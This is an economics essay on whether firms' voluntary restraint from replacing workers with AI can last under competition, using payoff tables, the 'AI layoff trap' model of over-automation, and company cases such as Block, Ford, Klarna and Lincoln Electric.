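# When voluntary restraint on replacing workers with AI survives competition

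## What does it mean for a firm to hold back on replacing workers with AI?

AI labour substitution means having AI do tasks that a company used to pay people to do. Layoffs are its most visible form, but a company can reach the same headcount by not replacing people who quit or by letting contractors' agreements run out. Some companies promise to replace workers with AI more slowly than they could. Others, mostly AI developers, promise to keep costly tests and limits on what they release. Restraint is voluntary when a company gives up a profitable action that no law or contract forbids. Its competitors can still take that action, so the restraint may not last.

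Under that definition, a firm holds back only if replacing its workers would be profitable. A company that keeps its call centre because customers hang up on the chatbot is not holding back, since it makes money by doing so. Nor is a company whose software cannot yet do the job, which probably described most firms at the start of 2026. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) cites a 2025 McKinsey report in which nearly two-thirds of firms had yet to scale up their use of AI, and a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that AI had had no major effect on their operations so far. Such firms could promise to replace nobody without giving up any profit. The share of firms that would lose profit by holding back has presumably grown since.

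A promise counts as costly restraint only if it changes what the firm does and leaves it with less profit than it would otherwise have made. The time span matters too, because a firm that keeps its junior staff through a lean year so that it has experienced people later is investing, even if its profit falls that year. Outsiders find this hard to judge because they see what the firm did but not what it would have done without the promise.

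### Slower replacement and safer release

A firm that restrains the pace of substitution lays off fewer workers, freezes hiring for less time or cuts contractors less than it profitably could. Each month it pays wages that AI would have saved, and this cost rises as AI gets cheaper. The workers who keep their jobs benefit, as do the businesses where they spend their pay, some of which may be the firm's rivals.

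A deployment safeguard is a test, limit or monitor that a developer applies before or during the release of an AI system. The burden on the developer comes mostly around the release. The developer spends staff time and computing power on tests, waits weeks in which a rival can sign up customers, and loses sales when a limit blocks something customers would have paid for. Safeguards protect users and strangers whom a faulty or misused system could have hurt. They also benefit other developers, because one bad accident could bring distrust or strict rules on the whole industry.

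A developer can take great care over safeguards without slowing the replacement of workers, for instance by thoroughly testing a product whose whole selling point is that it replaces support staff. Restraint on replacing workers is also easier to check than care over safeguards. A company struggles to hide the departure of thousands of employees, but it can shorten a safety test without anyone outside noticing for months. The two overlap in at least one case, when an employer keeps a person to review the AI's decisions, because that person's job is itself a safeguard.

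### How much replacement employers report

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies the job cuts US employers announce. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total at 75,321 for November 2026 and 692,510 for the year to that point, 41% below the same months of 2025. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28%, according to HRD America's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). AI was named in 142,393 cuts for the year so far, about 21% of the total and up 160% on a year earlier, and in 214,218 since 2023. The monthly AI figure varies widely, and in October it was only 1,265. It is also based on the reasons employers give, which may not be why they cut. An economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, quoted in Green's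 *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), does not see mass replacement in the labour data. But the tally can also understate replacement, because it leaves out vacancies that firms quietly leave open.

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, made the year's most discussed cut. On 26 February its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would go from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and credited AI tools combined with smaller teams. He said the business was strong, and gross profit had risen 24% in the previous quarter. The shares rose nearly 18% the next day. But Dorsey also conceded, as Angelo reports, that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, and Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes the suspicion that companies blame AI for ordinary cost-cutting. Block's later results do not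 settle how much AI had to do with the cuts. In August Dorsey said that Block was building and shipping products faster with the smaller staff, according to Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*. Adjusted operating income then rose 92% in the third quarter, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise almost entirely to consumer lending. Procter & Gamble is moving more slowly. It wants between 20% and 30% fewer people working in product supply by 2030, and has given AI as one of the reasons, according to HRD America. Its slower schedule may reflect the time it takes to reorganise factories and warehouses rather than restraint.

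### Two firms and one table

Suppose two firms, A and B, are the main employers and the main sellers in a town. While both keep their staff, each makes a profit of $10 million a year. Each also pays $10 million a year in wages for work that AI could do for $4 million, so replacing its workers would save it $6 million. But people who lose their jobs spend less, and layoffs at either firm would reduce spending at the two firms by $8 million in total, $4 million at each.

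If A automates alone, it saves 6 and loses 4 in sales, so its profit rises from 10 to 12. B saves nothing and loses 4, so its profit falls from 10 to 6. If both automate, each saves 6 but loses 4 from its own automation and 4 from the other's, so each ends with a profit of 8.

| | B holds back | B automates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| **A automates** | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

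A has no reason to count the 4 that its layoffs cost B. That loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that a decision places on someone who has no part in making it. It is a demand externality because it comes through customers' spending.

If B holds back, A makes 12 by automating and 10 by holding back. If B automates, A makes 8 by automating and 6 by holding back. Automating is therefore A's dominant strategy, the best choice for a player whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both automate and each makes 8, when each could have made 10 if both had held back. This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If A alone went back to employing people, it would make 6 instead of 8. A game in which every player has a dominant strategy, and all of them end up worse off for following it, is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

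A does best when it automates and B does not, because A keeps the savings and still sells to people whose wages B pays. This is free riding, or benefiting from others' restraint without holding back oneself. Holding back costs A 2 and is worth 4 to B, so each firm would agree to hold back in return for the other doing the same, if it could trust the other to keep its word.

The numbers are invented, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives the same structure for a whole sector of competing firms. The dilemma depends on how much spending is lost. If one firm's layoffs took away less than 6, both firms would make more than 10 when both automated, and the owners would have no common reason to hold back, although the workers would still want them to. If the loss were above 12, a firm that automated would lose more in its own sales than it saved, so it would keep its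 staff unprompted. A loss of 8 for every 10 of wages is more realistic for a company town than for a national economy, where spending is spread across thousands of firms and many people find other work.

Talking is not enough to make the two firms hold back in this game, but it could be if the payoffs were different. Suppose a firm that automates alone attracts angry press coverage that costs it 3, while neither firm is singled out if both automate. The lone automator's profit falls from 12 to 9, and the other payoffs stay the same. Now A prefers to hold back if B does (10 against 9) and to automate if B does (8 against 6). There are two Nash equilibria, one where both hold back and earn 10 each and one where both automate and earn 8 each. Reaching the better one is a coordination problem, and talking can solve it because a firm that believes the other's promise wants to keep its own. But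 A must be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back before holding back gives A the higher expected profit.

In the original table, even if A is certain that B will keep its promise, A's best reply is to break its own and collect 12. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make this distinction central to their argument. They describe talk among firms in the dilemma as cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and change nobody's best choice.

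### Enforcement and its substitutes

Enforcement means that a court, a regulator or some other outside body can penalize a firm for breaking its promise. A no-layoff clause in a union contract can be enforced, but a promise in a chief executive's blog post generally can't. In the original table, a fine of 3 on any firm that automates would reduce its payoff from 12 to 9 if the other firm holds back, and from 8 to 5 if the other firm also automates. Holding back would then be the dominant strategy, since it yields 10 in the first case and 6 in the second. Any fine above 2 would have the same effect.

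Compare this with the bad press, which also cost 3. The fine hits every firm that automates, so it works whatever the rival does. The bad press hits only a firm that automates alone, so it protects restraint that already exists and does nothing once both firms have given up. Much of what can stand in for enforcement has some weakness of this sort:

- Private gain. The firm may get something from holding back that the table leaves out, such as lower staff turnover or customers who pay more to deal with a person. If that is worth more than 2 a year to A, then A holds back whatever B does. By the strict definition this is no longer restraint, since the firm is not giving up any profit.
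- Reputation. Customers, recruits or investors may punish a firm that breaks its word, but only if they find out and care. In Block's case investors pushed the other way, though Block had made no promise to break.
- Retaliation. If the same firms meet year after year, B can answer A's breach by automating too. A gains 2 in the first year and then makes 8 a year instead of 10 for as long as B keeps it up. Whether that deters A depends on how much A cares about later years and how soon B notices.
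- The threat of a law. Firms may hold back to persuade legislators that no rule is necessary. But all the firms in a trade enjoy the absence of a rule, including those that did nothing to earn it, so free riding returns by another door.

### Can a promise last without enforcement?

The case that voluntary restraint cannot survive competition is that no agreement to hold back is self-enforcing. An agreement is self-enforcing if each member prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, with no outside penalty. No promise to hold back in the table passes that test. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that, because automating is a dominant strategy, "no voluntary agreement among firms is self-enforcing". In their model, this holds even if firms have good intentions and can all see the damage coming. Events in 2026 have so far fit this argument. Investors rewarded Block for cutting jobs,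 Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and the economist Anton Korinek told Fortune that competition may push others to follow once a few companies start.

People who think some promises can last can accept the arithmetic but object that real firms are often playing a different game. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms all choose once, at the same time, and have no later chance to respond to a breach. Most firms compete with the same rivals for years, and they also have customers to keep, staff to recruit and governments to worry about. Any of these can reduce the reward for defecting by 2. On this view, whether voluntary restraint works depends on how large the temptation to defect is in a given trade, how quickly a breach is discovered, and how many firms have to join before holding back is worth it to each of them.

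The hardest problem for this second view is that the temptation to break ranks grows as AI gets cheaper. If the cost of AI in the example falls from 4 to 3, the gain from breaking ranks rises from 2 to 3, and a penalty that was just big enough to prevent it becomes too small. If the cost falls below 2, each firm saves more than the 8 it loses in sales when both automate, so the owners would prefer that both automate. The firms then have no shared interest in restraint for an agreement to protect, and only the workers, or someone acting for them, still have a reason to want it.

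## When does holding back pay a single firm, whatever its rivals do?

A firm needs no pledge or penalty to keep its staff as long as keeping them earns it more than replacing them would save. The saving is the wage bill for a piece of work minus the price of having AI do it. The gains from keeping people include only what the firm itself collects, so sales that its layoffs would cost other firms do not count. For restraint to pay whatever rivals do, these gains must exceed the saving both when rivals keep their own staff and when they replace them.

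### What leaves with the workers

Experienced employees know things that nobody has written down, and a firm that lets them go may have nobody left to train or check its AI. Ford had not preserved what its veteran engineers knew before many of them left, which limited how early its AI systems could catch design faults, according to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*. By mid-2024 recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year, reports Rogelberg (2026) in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*. Over three years Ford hired 350 veterans, some of them former employees, to review designs, train juniors and reprogram the AI tools. Even at $200,000 each (my assumption, which would be high for some of them), they would cost $70 million a year, about 1.5% of the recall bill. Ford has since risen from 10th to first among mainstream brands in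 J.D. Power's survey of initial quality. The veterans can't be credited with all of that improvement, because Ford also uses more than 1,000 AI inspection cameras across 33 plants.

The value of effort is harder to estimate. An efficiency wage is pay above what a firm needs to offer to fill a job, which earns back its cost because people work harder and quit less. In George Akerlof's 1982 account, workers repay generous treatment with effort beyond the minimum. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that well-paid employees work hard for fear of losing their jobs. Job security matters in both accounts. Suppose a job pays $10,000 a year more than its holder could earn elsewhere. Someone who expects to keep it for five years has $50,000 to lose by slacking, but someone who expects AI to take it over in a year has only $10,000. The threat of dismissal motivates people only if good work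 can prevent it, and good work may not prevent replacement by software. An employee who expects to be replaced also has little reason to explain the job to the people building the replacement.

Two employer case studies support the idea that staff who trust their employer get more out of AI. *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes how IBM interviewed employees about how they wanted to use AI, and how EXL, a data and AI company with more than 65,000 staff, surveyed 5,500 of them about its AI rules. At IBM, acting on feedback built trust, and room to experiment made people more likely to adopt the tools. At EXL, clear rules improved both compliance and innovation. But the accounts come from the companies' own managers, the findings concern adoption and compliance rather than profit or headcount, and a firm can consult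 its staff carefully and still replace them.

A reputation for replacing people may also make hiring more expensive. SHL, which sells employment tests, commissioned a survey of 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK. Among workers whom an employer had replaced with AI and then asked back, 51% wanted a substantial raise and 42% wanted assurances about their job security, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). Employers may not meet these demands. The research firm Forrester expects them to quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, but to bring the jobs back offshore or at much lower wages, according to Stan's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (2026). If Forrester is right, a firm that cuts too early can refill the jobs cheaply, so keeping staff saves it little on hiring.

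Customers may prefer people too. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, asked 5,801 US customers in early 2025 whom they trusted more for product recommendations. Human agents got 54% and AI got 32%, though customers who trust people more may not pay more to deal with them. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is closer to a real test. It launched an AI customer service agent in 2024, paused hiring, and in May 2025 began recruiting human agents again. A Forrester analyst told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and poor handling of complicated questions. Yet Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction, and by the third quarter of 2025 its AI was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. The preference for human service seems to have protected few jobs beyond those that involve difficult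 cases.

### How cheaper AI reverses the sum

Suppose a support department of 100 people costs a firm $6 million a year, and AI could do the work for $3 million. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| | AI costs 3 | AI costs 2 | AI costs 2 and makes fewer mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wage saving | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lost know-how | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Less effort and more resignations elsewhere in the firm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
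| Customers who leave | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Cost of AI errors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Total private gain from keeping staff | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Profit from replacing them | -0.5 | +0.5 | +1.7 |

At the first price, the firm keeps its staff because replacing them would lose it half a million dollars a year. Once AI costs less than $2.5 million, replacing them becomes more profitable. Better AI then increases that advantage, since it also reduces the losses from errors and departing customers. The firm would keep its staff at any AI price only if its private gains from doing so exceeded the whole $6 million wage bill.

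Some firms would not yet save money by replacing workers with AI. Rogelberg cites Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that AI still costs far more than human labour. A firm can also automate only part of a department, giving the simple queries to AI and keeping 30 people for the rest, which is roughly what Klarna did.

### Waiting while others go first

Uncertainty gives a firm another reason to hold off. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck make the general argument that being able to decide later is worth money when a decision is costly to undo and better information is on its way.

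Suppose replacing a department costs $2 million in severance and set-up. If the AI works, the firm gains $3 million a year for three years. If it doesn't, the firm loses $2 million in the first year and spends another $2 million on rehiring. Success is therefore worth $7 million and failure costs $6 million. With a 60% chance of success, replacing people now yields $1.8 million on average. If the firm instead waits a year and learns from a pilot whether the AI works, it gives up a year of savings but avoids the loss from failure. Success is then worth $4 million and failure costs nothing, for an average of $2.4 million. Waiting is better unless the chance of success is above two-thirds, even though replacing people immediately makes money on average whenever that chance is above 46%.

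Waiting only delays replacement, because the reason to wait disappears once the firm is confident that the AI works. A firm also gains most from waiting when rivals go first and their results are visible, but failures are often hard to see. An SHL executive told Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company ... wants you back*, that companies don't always publicize their reversals. If firms announce job cuts prominently but reverse them quietly, firms watching them will overestimate the chance of success and replace workers too soon.

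Rivals' choices also change the other gains from holding back. If every competitor switches to chatbots, a firm with human agents may win the customers who dislike chatbots. But if those competitors lay off many experienced workers, the firm can replace lost employees more easily, and its own staff have more reason to stay even if it treats them badly. The gains from trust and easy recruitment therefore shrink. Rivals may also pass their savings on as lower prices. This need not change which choice is more profitable, but it can leave the firm without the cash to wait for gains that take years to arrive.

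### What firms found after cutting

The most direct evidence on whether job cuts pay is a survey that Gartner (2026) ran in the third quarter of 2025. It covered 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that had tried or deployed AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported cutting staff. Companies reporting higher returns from the technology made cuts at nearly the same rate as those reporting modest gains or losses. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst who worked on the study, concluded that the returns come from making employees more productive. She told Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, that the cuts looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts".

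I would not read this as proof that keeping staff pays. The firms that kept everyone did no better than those that cut jobs, and only about 70 firms kept everyone. Small cuts would hardly change a company's returns anyway. The executives were also judging their own projects, before the AI models of 2026 came out.

Surveys of regret point the same way and have similar limits. In a 2025 survey of over 1,000 senior business leaders by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39% said they had cut jobs because of AI. Of those, 55%, or about a fifth of the whole sample, said it had been the wrong decision, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. *The AI hiring paradox*, from Robert Half, a staffing firm that profits when companies hire, reports that three in ten employers cut positions after adopting AI and later restored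 them. When the firm asked Canadian managers why they had restored positions, 38% said the AI needed more oversight than expected, but another 38% said demand had grown, which is not a sign that the AI had failed.

A firm may also reverse AI job cuts partly because of outside pressure. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, as ITPro reports. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime. Weeks later the bank withdrew the cuts and told Information Age that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations". The union was also pursuing disputes against the bank at the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, so the bank may have corrected a costly mistake, given in to pressure, or both.

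The private gains from restraint protect some workers much better than others, because layoffs damage trust and unfilled vacancies barely do. Among 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed in autumn 2025, 63% were shrinking their frontline staff by not replacing people who left, while 31% had made or planned layoffs because of AI. Klarna says it shrank this way from 5,527 employees in 2022 to about 2,907 in 2025, and it raised average pay for those who remained by nearly 60%, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. In effect, it used the salaries it saved to fund an efficiency wage. Contractors have even less protection. Duolingo's chief executive says the language-learning company has never laid off a full-time employee, but it planned to stop using contractors for work that AI can handle, according to Coacci (2025) in *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial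 AI memo 'did not give enough context'*.

### Employers that kept a no-layoff policy for decades

A few companies avoided layoffs long before AI, and for much longer than the few months of the 2020 no-layoff pledges. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio, formally guaranteed work to its longer-serving US employees in 1958. In return, they accept transfers to other jobs and weeks as short as 30 hours. Much of their pay comes from piece rates and a yearly bonus that depends on profit. When sales collapsed in the recession of the early 1980s, the company cut hours, sent factory volunteers out to sell small welding machines, and laid off none of the workers under the guarantee.

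Pay that varies with profit explains much of this. A firm might have a labour bill of $100 million, of which $30 million is bonuses. If it pays no bonuses in a slump and cuts the week from 40 hours to 30, the other $70 million falls to $52.5 million. Its labour costs fall by nearly half without any dismissals. An employer with fixed salaries would have to dismiss nearly half its staff to save as much.

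Ownership matters because a no-layoff guarantee pays off slowly. Suppose the guarantee earns a firm $1 million a year through effort and low turnover. One year in ten is so bad that keeping it costs $6 million, which leaves the firm $4 million ahead over the decade. But in the bad year, breaking the promise saves $6 million at once and costs $1 million a year afterwards, so keeping it pays only for an owner who looks more than six years ahead. An investor who plans to sell in three years would break it. The Lincoln family and the company's employees held much of the stock for decades. Torani, a syrup maker that Stan credits with 103 years without a layoff, is privately held.

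For decades IBM moved and retrained people rather than laying them off, which it could afford because its sheltered mainframe market gave it high margins. Smaller, cheaper machines then reduced those margins. IBM first shrank through early retirement and buyouts, lost about $5 billion in 1992, and gave up the policy with its first layoffs in 1993. *CEO vows not to 'fire anyone because of A.I.'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that thirty years later IBM's chief executive said he could see AI and automation replacing 30% of back-office jobs within five years, and planned to get there by slowing or suspending hiring.

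These histories make the policy look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out firms that kept everyone on and went bankrupt. They are also mostly about recessions, after which the work comes back. Lincoln guarantees its workers employment but not particular tasks, so it can automate a job and move the worker to another. Whether that is enough to avoid layoffs depends on how fast AI replaces labour. If 4% of employees leave each year and AI takes over 3% of the work each year, a firm with steady sales never needs a layoff. If AI takes over 10%, the firm has a surplus of 6% of its staff in the first year alone, and cutting everyone's hours only spreads that surplus across the staff.

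### Is this restraint or just good management?

A sceptic can object that none of these employers held back in the strict sense, since keeping their staff was more profitable. I think this is right about Ford and Klarna, which brought people back because AI had done worse than they expected. Their cases are therefore little evidence of whether a firm would keep a promise not to replace workers once AI can do their jobs.

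The objection is weaker against a no-layoff guarantee. Lincoln could not have gained the benefits of its guarantee if it had decided each year whether to honour it, because employees would have known that it would lapse as soon as it became expensive. Keeping it in the early 1980s was a sacrifice at the time, even if it was a good investment over thirty years. Most firms that are merely well managed never have to make such a choice.

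But that defence works only if good years follow the bad one. Suppose the guarantee still earns $1 million a year, while AI would save the firm $0.5 million this year, $1 million next year, $1.5 million the year after, and so on. From the third year the guarantee costs more than it earns, and no later year makes up the loss. A firm that kept its promise after that would be restraining itself in the strict sense, at its owners' expense every year.

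## Why does competition push firms to automate faster than they would jointly choose?

In the two-firm town, each firm ignored the sales that its layoffs cost the other, and both ended up worse off. The model that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas published in March 2026 extends this example to any number of firms and lets each firm choose what share of its work to automate. It gives a formula for how much more competing firms automate than they would jointly choose, but almost every term in the formula rests on an assumption that critics can dispute.

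### The model, step by step

A sector has N equal firms, each with L tasks. A firm pays w to have a person do a task or c to have AI do it, so it saves s = w − c on every task it automates. It also pays an integration cost to reorganise work around the AI. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so the integration cost rises with each further task. Once a firm has automated a share a of its tasks, integrating the next one costs k × a, where a high k means that integration is difficult.

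Automation also reduces demand. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. A worker who loses a task to AI recovers a share η of the lost pay, through another job or through benefits. Each automated task therefore removes this much spending from the sector:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms sell the same product at the same price and split customers' spending equally. Whenever any one of them automates a task, each of them loses ℓ/N in sales. If firm i automates a share aᵢ and the average across the sector is ā, its profit is

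constant + L × (s·aᵢ − ℓ·ā − k·aᵢ²/2)

where the constant is what it would earn if nobody automated anything.

When a firm considers one more task, it gains s, loses ℓ/N of its own sales and pays k × a for integration. It stops when the gain no longer covers the two costs, at a share of

(s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss of ℓ, because the sales that one firm's layoffs take from another come out of the same total. They would stop earlier, at

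(s − ℓ)/k

The difference between the two shares is the over-automation gap, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. The gap does not depend on the saving s, because cheaper AI raises both shares by the same amount. A monopolist (N = 1) has no gap because it bears all the lost sales itself.

In the model, the first task is worth automating only if s exceeds ℓ/N, so the number of firms, N, must exceed the threshold N* = ℓ/s. If AI saves 40 cents per dollar of wages and each dollar of lost wages reduces the sector's sales by a full dollar, N* is 2.5, and firms would start automating only if there were at least three of them.

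In this basic version, no firm reacts to any other, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the outcome an arms race. Rivals' choices do not appear in the formula for a firm's best share, so a firm would automate just as much if it knew that its rivals would automate nothing. More competitors make the problem worse because each firm then bears a smaller part of the loss it causes. "Every firm feels a tiny pinch", as Tsoukalas put it in HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*.

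### Seven firms with a $100 million wage bill

Suppose seven firms each pay $100 million in wages. AI does the same work for 30% of the wage cost, so s is 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of any pay they lose, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The integration cost k is 1.

Each firm bears a seventh of the lost demand, 0.05, so it automates (0.7 − 0.05)/1 = 65% of its tasks. The jointly best share accounts for the full loss of 0.35 and is (0.7 − 0.35)/1 = 35%. Compared with no automation, each firm earns $1.6 million more at 65% (0.016L in the model's units) and would earn $6.1 million more at 35% (0.061L). Workers' total income, including what they recover elsewhere, falls to 54.5% of its starting level at 65% automation and to 75.5% at 35%.

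The table shows what one firm gains or loses, in millions of dollars, compared with a sector that automates nothing.

| | Other six automate 35% | Other six automate 65% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **This firm automates 35%** | +6.1 | −2.9 |
| **This firm automates 65%** | +10.6 | +1.6 |

A firm gains $4.5 million by moving from 35% to 65% in either column. If it alone stays at 35%, it ends up worse off than if AI had never arrived, because layoffs at the other six firms reduce its sales and its own savings are too small to make up for the loss.

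A few competing firms are enough to produce most of the gap. It is 17.5 percentage points with two firms and 30 with seven, and it can never exceed 35 however many firms there are. In an industry with a handful of large employers, the gap is therefore much closer to what it would be with many firms than with one.

The jointly best share of 35% is based only on the owners' profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also work out what a planner who cares about both profit and workers' income would choose. With these numbers, a planner who valued a dollar of workers' income at half a dollar of profit would automate nothing.

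### When it becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma

If integration costs nothing (k = 0), automating any task changes the firm's profit by the same amount, s − ℓ/N, so the firm automates either everything or nothing. With more than N* firms, automating everything is a dominant strategy. In the two-firm town, N* is the total demand loss of 8 divided by the saving of 6, or 1.33, so both firms automate.

As in the town, owners regret this outcome only if the lost demand exceeds the saving, and in the seven-firm example it doesn't. If integration were free, all seven firms would automate everything, and each would earn $35 million more than if none had automated. With the same spending habits and recovery of lost pay, the firms would face a strict Prisoner's Dilemma only if AI cost more than 65 cents for each dollar of wages it replaced.

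Owners' common interest in restraint is strongest when AI is somewhat hard to adopt and disappears once adoption is easy. The gap widens as integration gets easier, but only until the competing firms have automated all their work. In the seven-firm example, it grows from 30 points when k is 1 to 46 points when k is 0.65, where the competing firms automate everything and the jointly best share is 54%. If k falls further, only the jointly best share can still rise, so the gap shrinks. It closes when k is 0.35, where the jointly best share also reaches 100% and workers' losses are greatest.

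### Better AI and the contest for customers

So far we have assumed that AI does the same work as a person for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more per task. A firm that automates more than its rivals then has more to sell and takes a larger share of the sector's customers, which gives it a reason to automate beyond the wage saving. But all the firms have the same incentive, so they expand together and no firm's market share changes. The sector's total sales depend on how much customers have to spend, which extra output does not increase. The level of automation that is best for the firms jointly therefore stays the same, while the level they choose under competition rises.

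Better AI can make the owners worse off, even when it is already cheap enough for some automation to benefit them all. Suppose each of the seven firms has sales of $150 million before any automation, and AI produces 20% more per task than a person. In the model, the firms then automate about 83% of their tasks instead of 65%, although the share that would be best for them jointly is still 35%. Each firm earns $5.3 million less than if nobody had automated.

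Customers still gain, because the same spending now buys more goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, which adds up incomes and profits in money, understates this gain. Their result concerns firms' incentives and does not establish that society is poorer overall.

The contest for customers is also closer to what people usually mean by an arms race. In Unpopular Front, John Ganz connects the paper to the economist James Crotty, who argued that firms make investments they doubt will be profitable because they fear what will happen if a competitor invests first. Ganz thinks the paper's remedy, a tax on automation, is too mild for the problem, and wants society to coordinate investment decisions. If Crotty is right, firms may automate more than even this version of the model predicts, because firms in the model know exactly how much automation will earn them.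 But if firms automate only because they fear each other, they have a coordination problem that an agreement might solve.

### What if displaced workers find good jobs?

The example assumes that workers recover 30% of lost pay, and the gap is very sensitive to this figure. The table changes η and keeps everything else the same.

| Share of lost pay recovered (η) | Competing firms automate | Jointly best share | Gap in points |
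| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 30.0 |
| 75% | 68.2% | 57.5% | 10.7 |
| 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| 120% | 71.4% | 80.0% | −8.6 |

If displaced workers find equally good jobs, demand does not fall, and competing firms automate the share of work that is jointly best for them. If the workers find better jobs, firms automate too little, because most of the extra spending from each firm's automation goes to its rivals. A pledge to automate less would then reduce the firms' joint profit.

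Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think η is below 1, citing a 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. It found that long-serving workers who left distressed firms suffered lasting earnings losses averaging about 25%. If AI had the same effect, η would eventually settle near 75%, and the gap would be about a third of the one in the main example. The gap would be larger in the first years, while people were still looking for work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas seem to accept that timing matters, since a later version of their abstract, which Ganz quotes, places the model in a "transitioning economy".

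Lower wages do not close the gap either. If layoffs push wages down by a fifth, AI saves the seven firms less and they automate 46% of tasks instead of 65%. But the share that would be best for them jointly also falls, to 22%, so the gap is still 24 points.

### Where do the savings go?

The most common objection is that money saved on wages does not disappear, but goes to the firm's owners, to its customers through lower prices, or toward something else. Most published versions of this argument target a scenario that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite from Citrini Research, an investment research firm. In it, AI layoffs reduce spending, which leads to more layoffs and eventually a crash. Fortune (2026) objected in February that the scenario assumes displaced wages permanently vanish from the economy. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argues that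 output cannot keep growing while every kind of spending shrinks, because total output and total spending are the same sum counted two ways.

This is a strong objection to the idea that output could boom with nobody to buy it. It is a weaker objection to the layoff trap, which requires only that some of the money leave the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend part of their profits on the sector's products. If owners spend half, the seven firms automate 61% of their tasks and the gap narrows only from 30 points to 26, because the extra spending is also divided among the seven firms. For the same reason, no firm would volunteer to share its profits with its workers to keep up demand. It would get back about 7 cents in sales for each dollar it gave away.

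A more serious omission is the money that firms pay for AI. In the model this money is a cost to the firm but nobody's income. In reality it pays the staff of AI companies, the builders of data centres and the electricity suppliers, who also spend their income. If these people spent half of it in the sector, as the sector's own workers do, the 30 cents that AI costs per dollar of wages would bring back 15 cents in sales. ℓ would fall from 0.35 to 0.20 and the gap from 30 points to 17. But much of this income may go to other countries, in which case a country that imports its AI gets little of the benefit.

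### Prices and policy

Albrecht also objects that falling prices would slow the spiral, because AI lets firms produce more, which lowers prices and leads people to buy more. The layoff trap does include falling prices, but it fixes the share of income that workers spend in the sector, so they buy more of the cheaper product with the same money and the firms' total revenue stays the same. Whether lower prices would help the firms depends on how people respond. If cheaper legal advice led people to spend more on lawyers in total, demand would grow with automation and the gap would shrink. If people instead spent what they saved on cheaper insurance on holidays, the extra demand would go to hotels rather than insurers.

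Prices may also be slow to fall. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to bring larger productivity gains over the following three years and to reduce employment moderately. The firms did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If they are right, most of the savings will go to owners at first, rather than to customers. But firms may misjudge this, since a price cut by one competitor can force the others to follow.

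Governments and central banks can also support demand. When displaced workers spend less, a central bank can cut interest rates so that other people borrow and spend more. The effect on the gap depends on whether the support responds to layoffs. A fixed payment to everybody, such as a universal basic income, raises all the firms' sales by the same amount however much they automate, so it doesn't change the gap. Support that grows with each layoff, such as wage insurance for displaced workers, raises η and narrows the gap. A central bank that made up every dollar of lost spending would remove the gap. This would be hard to do for one sector, or quickly enough for layoffs that happen within months. The model doesn't include a central bank's attempt to do it.

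### How much of the lost spending was the sector's own?

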